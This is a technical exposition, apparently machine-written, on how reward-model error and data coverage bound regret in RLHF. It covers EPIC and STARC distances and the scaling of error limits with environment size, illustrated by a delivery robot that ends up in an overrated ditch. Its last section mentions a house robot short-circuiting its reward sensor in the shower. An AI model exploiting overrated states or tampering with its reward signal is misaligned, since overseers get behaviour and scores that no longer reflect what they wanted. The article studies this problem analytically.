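# How Accurate a Reward Model Must Be as Environments Get Larger

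## Reward models, regret and coverage

A reward model is a learned function that estimates how good an action or a response is. Engineers use one when they cannot write the true reward as a formula, as with the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. They fit the reward model to human judgements of examples, then train a policy (the rule by which a system chooses what to do) to earn high scores from it. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

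A policy trained to maximize a reward model's score can do badly by the true reward even if the model is right on 99.9% of its data. The other 0.1% may contain a situation that the model scores far too high, and the policy will go there every time instead of once in a thousand. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on how far the policy can move away from the data, and a larger environment usually lets it move farther.

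### Policies, returns and regret

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state once the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, scale to lie between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its return is the total reward it can expect. In a task without a fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less:

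$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In a task with a fixed number of steps $H$ (the horizon), the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards over those steps.

A policy's occupancy is the distribution of state-action pairs that it visits, again with later steps discounted:

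$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy, times the effective horizon: $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. An error in the reward of a state-action pair therefore distorts the policy's return in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair.

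Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy obtained. Often the best policy is too demanding a standard, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure regret against any named comparison policy $\pi^\star$ instead: $J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi)$. (In online learning the same word means the shortfall that builds up while a system is still learning. Here it always means the shortfall of the finished policy.)

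In an example with one step and three actions, a delivery robot crosses a field by the road, by a footpath or through a ditch. The reward model learned from 1,000 logged trips, of which 900 took the road, 99 the footpath and one the ditch. Its reward estimates are exact for the road and the footpath, but its error for the ditch is as large as possible.

| Route | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
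|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Footpath | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ditch | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the trips in its log, but the policy that maximises the learned reward takes the ditch on every trip. That policy has a learned return of 1 and a true return of 0. The best policy takes the footpath and has a true return of 0.8, so the regret is 0.8.

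### Measuring reward error

Here $d$ is the data distribution, $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the learned one. Three measures of the gap between the two rewards recur in the literature. The average reward error is $\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_d\,|\hat r - r|$. The root-mean-square reward error is $\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_d\,(\hat r - r)^2}$, which gives large mistakes more weight. The worst-case reward error $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the largest value of $|\hat r - r|$ at any point, however rare. These errors always satisfy $\varepsilon \le \varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon_\infty$. For the robot they are 0.001, about 0.032 and 1.

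That spread is as wide as it can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average error of 0.001 allows $\varepsilon_2$ to be anything from 0.001 (an error of 0.001 on every trip) to $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$ (an error of 1 on one trip in a thousand). The robot's reward model is at the upper end of this range.

A small worst-case error would make the problem easy, since no policy could find a mistake larger than $\varepsilon_\infty$. But the worst-case error is hard to estimate from a sample of the data. A test set of a hundred trips would miss the ditch about nine times in ten. Guarantees for learned rewards therefore mostly start from $\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon_2$. Huang and colleagues use the squared error for a single prompt, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) averages it over the prompts in the reward model's training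 data.

Both quantities have drawbacks. Tang and colleagues point out that engineers typically cannot observe the squared error directly, because people who compare two answers never reveal the true reward of either. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects that squared error depends on the scale of the learned reward. Doubling every learned reward changes the squared error but not the response chosen by best-of-N, a method that draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. Huang and colleagues concede that squared error may not be the tightest notion and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

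### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the data contain what a policy does. The crudest measure, the minimum coverage probability $d_{\min}$, ignores the policy. It is the smallest probability that the data distribution gives to any state-action pair, here 0.001 for the ditch. Chen and colleagues call the same quantity the minimum state-action occupancy and use it to describe how the least-visited pair limits learning from a single stream of experience. They assume a known reward and study unknown transitions, the reverse of the situation here, but $d_{\min}$ still applies because it describes only the data.

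The other two measures compare the data with a particular policy, through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$C_\infty(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\right].$$

The worst-case density ratio, $C_\infty$, is the largest factor by which the policy makes any state-action pair more likely than the data do. The average coverage coefficient, $C$, is the average of the same ratio, weighted by how often the policy visits each pair. $C$ is at least 1, an average cannot exceed a maximum, and no policy can visit a pair with probability above 1, so $1 \le C \le C_\infty \le 1/d_{\min}$.

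For a robot that always takes the same route, both ratios are 1 divided by that route's share of the data. That gives 1.11 for the road, 10.1 for the footpath and 1,000 for the ditch, the last of which equals $1/d_{\min}$. The two measures come apart for policies that mix. Consider a robot that behaves almost as the log does but takes the ditch ten times as often, on 1% of trips, with the road making up the difference at 89.1%. Its ratios are 0.99 for the road, 1 for the footpath and 10 for the ditch. So $C_\infty = 10$, about the same as for the robot that always takes the footpath, while

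$$C = 0.891 \times 0.99 + 0.099 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 \approx 1.08.$$

This robot is as far from the data as the footpath robot when measured by the worst-case ratio, but it is very close to the data when measured by the average, because 99 of its 100 trips resemble those in the data.

One comparison policy deserves a calculation of its own. Call some set of outcomes good, and let $p$ be the probability that the data distribution gives to the set. Now take the data distribution restricted to the good set: sample from the data, throw away everything that is not good, and keep the rest. This policy produces each good outcome with probability $d/p$ and all others with probability 0. The ratio is then $1/p$ on every outcome that it ever produces, and so

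$$C = C_\infty = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If one outcome in twenty is good, then $C = 20$, however many possible outcomes there are. No policy that produces only good outcomes has a smaller $C$. By contrast, $1/d_{\min}$ is at least as large as the number of state-action pairs. Much of what follows depends on which of these quantities a guarantee contains.

It matters just as much which policies the log covers. The log covers the best policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 10.1, but the robot still ends up in the ditch because the policy that training selects has a coefficient of 1,000. Researchers distinguish single-policy coverage, which concerns only the comparison policy, from all-policy coverage, which requires a bounded ratio for every policy that training might return. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers fitting a reward model once and then using it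 with an arbitrary learning algorithm. Its guarantee for this case needs all-policy coverage, since the algorithm may return any policy in the class. Single-policy coverage suffices only for methods that deliberately discount high scores in thinly covered places.

The single-policy coefficient also has a practical problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient for the optimal policy can't be computed exactly from data because the optimal policy is unknown, so practitioners approximate it. The coefficient is easier to estimate for a known policy, at least with language models, because they provide a probability for any given response.

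Two standard divergences measure the same kind of distance, and training methods often use one of them as a penalty:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d) = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\left[\log\frac{d^\pi}{d}\right], \qquad \chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\left(\frac{d^\pi}{d}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Expanding the square shows that $\chi^2 = C - 1$, so limiting $\chi^2$ is equivalent to limiting average coverage. (This uses the definition in Chen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half, so their $\chi^2$ equals $\frac12(C-1)$.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, averages the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the influence of the large ratios that cause the harm. It satisfies $\mathrm{KL} \le \log C$, with equality for the restricted policy, where both sides are $\log(1/p)$, but this inequality gives no upper limit on $C$.

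| Robot's policy | $C_\infty$ | $C$ | $\chi^2$ | KL | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the road | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Always the footpath | 10.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Always the ditch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 6.9 | 0 |
| As the data, ditch on 1% of trips | 10 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

From the footpath to the ditch $C$ grows a hundredfold and KL only threefold.

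### Two descriptions of a language model

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Theorists fit language models into the framework above in two ways.

In the coarser description, the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action, which makes the task a one-step MDP, or contextual bandit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that many RLHF methods simplify the problem in this way. The data distribution is then typically the base model, the language model from which further training or sampling starts, and $C$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to whole responses.

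In the finer description, which Han and Hu (2026) set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the state is the prompt together with all the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition deterministically appends that token to the text. Every reward is zero until the model produces the token that ends the response, when the finished text receives its score. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the expected reward is the same in both descriptions.

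Regret is therefore also the same under both descriptions. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and responses of length $H$, the coarse description has one step and $V^H$ actions per prompt, while the fine one has $H$ steps with $V$ actions each, and its number of possible states grows by a factor of $V$ with each token. A guarantee that depends on the number of states or steps will therefore look very different under the two descriptions. When a user or tool replies between turns of a conversation, the next state depends on something outside the model, and *SeeUPO* (2026) treats even the whole-response description as an MDP with several steps.

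The finer description would improve coverage in most MDPs, but it doesn't for a language model. Jia and colleagues compare the largest density ratio over state-action pairs with the largest ratio over entire trajectories, and show that the first is never greater and can be exponentially smaller. This is because many paths can lead through the same state, and a state's occupancy sums the probabilities of all of them, so a policy can take unusual paths and still visit familiar states. A language model's state contains the entire text, so only one path leads to it. At the final token, the occupancy of the state-action pair is the probability of the whole response, and the two largest ratios are therefore equal.

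### Vacuous bounds

A regret bound is vacuous if it is no smaller than the largest possible regret. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can have regret above 100, so a theorem that guarantees regret below 250 tells us nothing new. The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards. Jia and colleagues require the total reward over a trajectory to lie between 0 and 1, so a regret bound of 5 is vacuous in their setting, but it would be informative in a hundred-step task with up to one unit of reward per step. Huang and colleagues say their comparison of two bounds is meaningful only in the non-trivial regime, where $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_2$ is below the largest possible reward.

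Tang and colleagues use the same product, $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_2$, to bound the gap between a policy's learned return and its true return. For the robot that always takes the footpath, the bound is about 0.10, so its learned return of 0.8 means its true return is at least 0.7. For the robot in the ditch, the bound is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.001} = 1$, which is the full range of the reward and so guarantees nothing.

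The bound is tight here, since the ditch robot's learned return is wrong by 1. But a vacuous bound is not evidence that a policy is bad. Another reward model could be exact on the footpath and the ditch and wrong by 0.033 on the road. Its root-mean-square error would also be 0.032, and the bound for the ditch would again be 1, even though this model scores the ditch perfectly.

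## The basic bound from average reward error to regret

The average reward error $\varepsilon$ and the minimum coverage probability $d_{\min}$ are enough to bound regret. The bound follows from the definitions above alone, in a few lines of algebra.

### Derivation

Let $\pi^\star$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the learned reward $\hat r$. Write $J$ for true return and $\hat J$ for learned return, which is the same discounted sum with $\hat r$ in place of $r$. Adding and subtracting two learned returns splits the regret into three differences:

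$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle difference is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of any policy. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. Each remaining difference compares the two rewards under a single policy, and a return is just the average reward under the policy's occupancy, times $1/(1-\gamma)$. So

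$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\big).$$

This line shows which errors do harm. A reward model causes regret by underrating what the best policy does or overrating what the trained policy does. An error on a pair that both policies visit equally often cancels. For the delivery robot, the footpath contributes $(1-0)(0.8-0.8)=0$ and the ditch contributes $(0-1)(0-1)=1$. The sum is 1, but the robot's regret is 0.8. The middle difference accounts for the gap of 0.2, because the learned return is 0.8 for the footpath and 1 for the ditch.

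To bring in the data, take absolute values, then divide and multiply each term by $d(s,a)$:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\frac{|d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)|}{d(s,a)}\,|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|.$$

Replace the fraction by its largest value. What remains of the sum is $\sum d\,|r-\hat r|$, which is $\varepsilon$. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, and $d(s,a)$ is at least $d_{\min}$, so the fraction is at most $1/d_{\min}$. The basic bound follows:

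$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,d_{\min}}.$$

The largest possible regret is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is vacuous unless $\varepsilon<d_{\min}$. The average error must therefore be smaller than the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. This is a severe requirement when there are many pairs.

Someone who knows more about the two policies can do better. The gap between two occupancies is never larger than the larger occupancy, so $1/d_{\min}$ can give way to the larger of $C_\infty(\pi^\star)$ and $C_\infty(\hat\pi)$. For the root-mean-square error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

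$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\big(\sqrt{C(\pi^\star)}+\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\big)\,\varepsilon_2}{1-\gamma},$$

which applies to both policies the product that Tang and colleagues use for one. The trouble with these versions is that nobody knows $C_\infty(\hat\pi)$ or $C(\hat\pi)$ before training. Without some restriction on the policy, $1/d_{\min}$ is the ceiling that the data alone provide.

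### Why the dependence on coverage cannot be improved

A one-step problem with two actions is enough to show that the bound is tight. The good action has a true reward of 1 and the bad action 0. The bad action appears in the data with probability $p \le 1/2$, so $d_{\min}=p$. The reward model correctly gives the good action a score of 1, but it gives the bad action a score of 1 too.

Overrating the bad action by 1 gives an average error of only $p\times 1=p$. The two actions now tie, so a policy that always takes the bad action is optimal for the learned reward. Its regret is 1, which equals the basic bound of $p/p=1$. Slightly lowering the learned reward of the good action would break the tie while barely increasing $\varepsilon$. If the bad action makes up a millionth of the data, a reward model with an average error of one millionth can still produce the worst possible policy.

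The same holds for smaller errors. Suppose the good action has reward $x$ instead of 1, and the reward model gives the bad action $x$ too. The average error is $px$ and the regret is $x$, so regret equals $\varepsilon/d_{\min}$ for every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to $p$. Repeating the choice forever in a single state multiplies both the regret and the bound by $1/(1-\gamma)$. So no formula in $\varepsilon$, $d_{\min}$ and $\gamma$ alone can give a better bound.

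A better formula may still exist for a particular environment. Suppose that no policy can reach some state on more than 1% of steps, and that each action in that state makes up 0.5% of the data. Then no policy can make one of those actions more than twice as likely as it is in the data, but $1/d_{\min}$ is at least 200. The basic bound doesn't account for limits on how often policies can reach a state, and the two-action example has no such limits.

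### What the bound requires

The derivation uses the optimality of $\hat\pi$ for the learned reward only to drop the middle difference. That step only requires $\hat\pi$ to have at least as high a learned return as $\pi^\star$, so the bound also holds against any other policy whose learned return $\hat\pi$ matches or exceeds. If training leaves $\hat\pi$ short of the comparison policy's learned return by $\eta$, the bound grows by $\eta$. The actual regret may well shrink, as it would for a robot that never discovered the ditch.

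Both returns must also refer to the same environment. A policy trained in a simulator with the wrong transition probabilities is optimal for $\hat r$ in the simulator but perhaps not in the world, so the bound needs another term for the mismatch. The data must also include every state-action pair, or at least every pair that either policy visits. Otherwise $d_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

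The location of the errors matters most. The bound has to hold for every arrangement of errors with average $\varepsilon$, so it reflects the worst case. If the reward model is instead wrong by exactly $\varepsilon$ everywhere, regret is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ whatever the value of $d_{\min}$, because the absolute differences between two occupancies add up to at most 2. In a one-step task with $\varepsilon=d_{\min}=0.001$, this lowers the bound on regret from 1 to 0.002.

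Real errors presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. But the pessimistic case is less artificial than the word "adversary" suggests, because training optimizes the policy for learned return after the reward model is in place. This tends to favor policies that visit parts of the environment the model overrates, like the robot's ditch.

Skalse and Abate (2024) also use a worst case as their main definition of robustness in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which studies how to infer a reward from someone's behaviour. A single bad pair of rewards can violate this definition even if most pairs are harmless. They sketch an alternative that considers only a set of rewards, such as those of low complexity, that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Restricting reward errors in a similar way could tighten the basic bound,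 but someone would have to justify the restriction for the reward model at hand.

The bound requires little else. It holds whether people supplied scores or comparisons, whether the reward model is a table or a neural network, whichever policy produced the data, and whether or not the transitions are random. The number of examples does not appear in the bound because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the data distribution. Estimating $\varepsilon$ from a finite test set is a separate problem.

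### The EPIC distance

Average error also counts differences that cause no regret. If a reward model adds 0.1 to every true reward, then $\varepsilon=0.1$ but the regret is zero. As noted earlier, rescaling causes no regret either. The same is true of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so shaping can change every reward without changing the ranking of policies.

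The squared distance between two rewards can also be tiny even though they rank all policies in opposite orders, as Skalse and Abate point out. An example is any reward under which policies differ in return, scaled down almost to zero, and its negative. The basic bound still holds because the regret is tiny as well, but that regret may be the entire gap in return between the best and worst policies.

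*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores shifts, scale and shaping. The aim was to compare rewards without training a policy on each, partly because a trained policy can hide a bad reward. If a user prefers A to B to C but the model has learned to rank A over C over B, the agent goes to A and its behavior looks fine until A is unavailable.

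EPIC lets rewards depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Its computation starts by putting each reward into a canonical form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. Any shaping of $r$ cancels out of this expression. The next step is to compute the correlation $\rho$ between the canonical forms of the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

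$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposites.

Their regret theorem, in the notation used here, is

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K\,\|r\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(r,\hat r).$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the root-mean-square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. The coverage constant $K$ is a number such that, at every time step, $\pi^\star$ and $\hat\pi$ each make every transition at most $K$ times as likely as the coverage distribution does.

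The proof uses a version of the basic bound. Gleave and colleagues show, with an argument modeled on a 1994 article by Satinder Singh and Richard Yee, that regret is at most $2K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward error. They apply this to canonical rewards scaled to size 1. EPIC is half the root-mean-square distance between these scaled rewards, which contributes another factor of 2. Returning to the original reward contributes a factor of 4, because the canonical form adds three expectations to $r$, none larger in size than $r$. The constant 16 is the product of these factors, $2\times2\times4$.

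The 2 in front of $K$ appears because the proof bounds the error for each policy separately. Working with the difference of the two distributions instead, as in the derivation above, removes the 2 and lowers the 16 to 8.

If $d_{\min}$ now means the smallest probability of any transition, $K$ never needs to exceed $1/d_{\min}$ because, as with $C_\infty$, no policy can give a transition a probability above 1. The earlier definition of $d_{\min}$ also works if the next states in the data come from the environment. The policy and the data then share the factor $\Pr(s'\mid s,a)$, which cancels in the ratio and leaves a comparison of state-action pairs.

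Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show in a later paper that the step from a correlation to a distance holds only if the coverage distribution is the one used in the canonical form, which draws the next state independently of the current state and action. The smallest probability is then taken over all triples $(s,a,s')$, including transitions that never occur in the environment. With uniform coverage of these triples, Gleave and colleagues give $K\le|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ for $|\mathcal S|$ states and $|\mathcal A|$ actions, whereas uniform coverage of state-action pairs gives $1/d_{\min}=|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$.

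The constants make the theorem's bound uninformative for the delivery robot. We can treat each trip as a one-step task in a single state, with $\gamma=0$ and the log as the coverage distribution. Over the log, the true and learned rewards have a correlation of 0.94 and an EPIC distance of 0.17. With $K=1{,}000$ and $\|r\|_2\approx0.54$, the theorem bounds the regret by about 1,500, although the largest possible regret is 1. The correlation would have to exceed 0.9999999 for this bound to fall below 1. The basic bound gives exactly 1.

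Gleave and colleagues constructed a similar example in a simulated maze, where a point mass has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward they call Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Training on the true reward gives a return of −5.2, training on a reward learned by regression gives −5.5, and training on Mirage gives −30.4.

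| Source of the transitions | EPIC distance of the regression reward | EPIC distance of Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.026 | 0.397 |

On data from the random policy, Mirage looks like the better of the two rewards. On the expert's data it is indistinguishable from the true reward, because the expert does not go near the spot. Only data from the mixture exposes the error, because the mixture often gets past the wall and then wanders. For the four rewards learned in the ordinary way, small distances did go with high returns, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

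*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a much weaker relation. It covers searches that revise a reward over several rounds to improve the policy trained on it. On two sets of simulated control tasks, the rank correlations between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward and the benchmark score were −0.08 and +0.08. The transitions came from a competent policy, the kind of data on which Mirage looks perfect. The result is therefore weak evidence about EPIC under broad coverage, but it shows that a search can find a useful reward without getting closer to the reference.

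### The objection from STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that the EPIC theorem compares regret with the wrong quantity. The theorem's bound scales with $\|r\|_2$, the size of the reward. They say that what matters to the user is the range of achievable returns, $\Delta=\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)$, which is the largest regret a policy can have. $\|r\|_2$ can be very large even when $\Delta$ is very small. They prove that every environment has pairs of rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to zero, even though the best policy for one reward is the worst policy for the other.

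For example, suppose a fair coin decides the next state, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 100 for heads and −100 for tails, plus 1 if the agent chose action A. The learned reward is the same except that it adds the extra 1 for action B. The coin accounts for nearly all the variation in both rewards, so they are almost perfectly correlated, and with uniform coverage their EPIC distance is 0.005. But the policy affects only the extra 1, so an agent that optimizes the learned reward always chooses B. This is the worst possible policy under the true reward, so the regret equals $\Delta$.

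This does not contradict the EPIC theorem, whose right-hand side is large because it contains $\|r\|_2\approx100$. Gleave and colleagues wanted a distance that also works for unseen environments, and such a distance can't depend on whether the coin is fair. If the agent could choose how the coin lands, the learned reward would be an excellent guide, and 0.005 would be a reasonable distance. The objection seems right for a reward model that will be used in one known environment.

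The alternative that Skalse and colleagues propose is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which do use the transition probabilities. In one version, the calculation replaces each reward by

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')-V^\pi(s)\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$. This is the advantage of action $a$: how much better it is to take $a$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Averaging over the next state removes the coin. The calculation then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The two coin-toss rewards come out as exact opposites.

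For every STARC distance $D$ they prove two inequalities. There is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\Delta\,D(r,\hat r).$$

There is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with that ranking satisfies

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\ge\;L\,\Delta\,D(r,\hat r).$$

A small distance is thus sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret relative to $\Delta$, and any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors.

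EPIC has no lower bound of this kind. Suppose that one action in one state gives a reward of 1 or 0.1 depending on the next state, that all other rewards are zero, and that the learned reward swaps the two values. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions is positive, but in every environment both rank policies by how often they take that action in that state. Gleave and colleagues had already remarked that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, since in some environments all policies have the same return. The STARC inequality avoids this problem because $\Delta$ is zero in those environments.

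STARC also did better than EPIC in experiments. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the same norms. The rewards were random, so the test covers typical errors better than it covers a single large error in a rarely visited place.

The improvement requires computing $V^\pi$. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) objects that this can take about as much work as learning a policy, which is the work reward distances are meant to avoid. Sampling noise can also distort the estimated distances. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct value is 0. They estimated 1.71 for the exact opposite of the reward, so the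 ranking was still right.

### What the STARC constants depend on

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes STARC as giving upper and lower bounds on the difference in performance. Whether these bounds are informative depends on the constants $U$ and $L$, and the theorems prove only that these constants exist. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the definition behind the upper bound depends on the transition function and discount factor. $U$ can therefore differ between environments.

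In the proofs, $U$ includes three factors: $1/(1-\gamma)$, a conversion factor between the chosen norms, and the largest possible ratio between the size of a standardised reward and the range of returns it produces. $L$ is proportional to the diameter of a ball that fits inside the set of all occupancies, so $L$ is small when the agent's choices have little effect on which states it visits.

Rare situations matter again because of the ratio between size and range. Suppose an agent is in a common state 99.9% of the time and in a rare state 0.1% of the time, whatever it does. Action A is worth 1 more than B in the rare state and 0.001 more in the common state. The reward model is right about the rare state but ranks the two actions in the wrong order in the common one. With advantages and unweighted root-mean-square norms, the STARC distance is 0.001, because the large reward in the rare state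 dominates the comparison.

The agent then makes the wrong choice 99.9% of the time and loses half of $\Delta$, so $U$ must be at least about 500 in this environment. If the rare state is ten times rarer and the stakes in the common state are ten times smaller, $U$ must be at least about 5,000.

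## How the bound depends on the number of states

The basic bound contains no count of states or actions, but $d_{\min}$ has to shrink as an environment grows. The data distribution gives each of the $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ state-action pairs a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The smallest cannot exceed the average, so

$$d_{\min}\;\le\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|},$$

with equality only when every pair is equally common in the data. Even in that best case, the basic bound keeps regret within a permitted amount only if

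$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\times\text{permitted regret}}{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}.$$

### A small grid and a large one

Suppose a robot moves around a square grid with four actions in each cell and a discount factor of 0.9. Its designers permit a regret of 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible regret. A 10×10 grid has 400 state-action pairs, so the average reward error can be at most 0.1/400 = 0.00025. A 1,000×1,000 grid has four million pairs, and the limit falls to 0.000000025.

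When the data is spread evenly over the pairs, $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the number of pairs. The bound allows a total error of 0.1 on either grid, so $\varepsilon$ must be smaller on the larger grid. The allowed total doesn't grow with the grid because, in the worst case, all of the error is in one pair that the policy can repeat forever.

The earlier two-action example fits into the top left corner of the grid if the robot starts there and pushing against either wall leaves it in place. Suppose the true reward is 0.1 for pushing against the left wall and 0 for everything else, and the reward model also gives 0.1 for pushing against the top wall. The average error then equals the limit, and the regret can reach 1.

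Spreading the data evenly over the large grid is still wasteful, because the only states that matter are those a policy can reach before discounting makes their rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that starts in the corner gets almost none of its return from cells more than 50 steps away, and only 1,326 cells are within 50 steps. Suppose the data cover just those cells evenly, and the learned rewards elsewhere are arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1. The distant cells can add at most 0.09 to the regret, and the error limit for the nearby cells rises to about 0.000017, almost 700 times the earlier figure.

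A reward model that exceeds the limit on average error can still produce a good policy. Suppose someone estimates the reward of each pair separately by averaging noisy labels between 0 and 1, so that chance errors spread over all the pairs instead of gathering in one. A worst-case error of 0.05 keeps regret within its limit, because regret is at most $2\varepsilon_\infty/(1-\gamma)=1$. By Hoeffding's inequality for averages, 2,300 labels per pair achieve this on the small grid with 99% confidence, and 4,100 per pair on the large one. The average error on the large grid would still be thousands of times above 0.000000025.

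The total number of labels is another matter: about 900,000 for the small grid and 16 billion for the large one. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove that this kind of growth is unavoidable in one-step tasks without further structure. Their objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the data. When the penalty is weak, the best achievable regret from $N$ labels is of order

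$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,C_\infty}{N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C_\infty$ is the worst-case density ratio of the best policy. When the penalty is strong, regret falls faster, in proportion to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|C_\infty/N$. In both cases twice as many states require about twice as many labels for the same regret.

### Two misreported states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward differs from the true one in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The observed reward plays the role of a learned reward. Rewards in their model depend only on the state, so the relevant count is $|\mathcal S|$.

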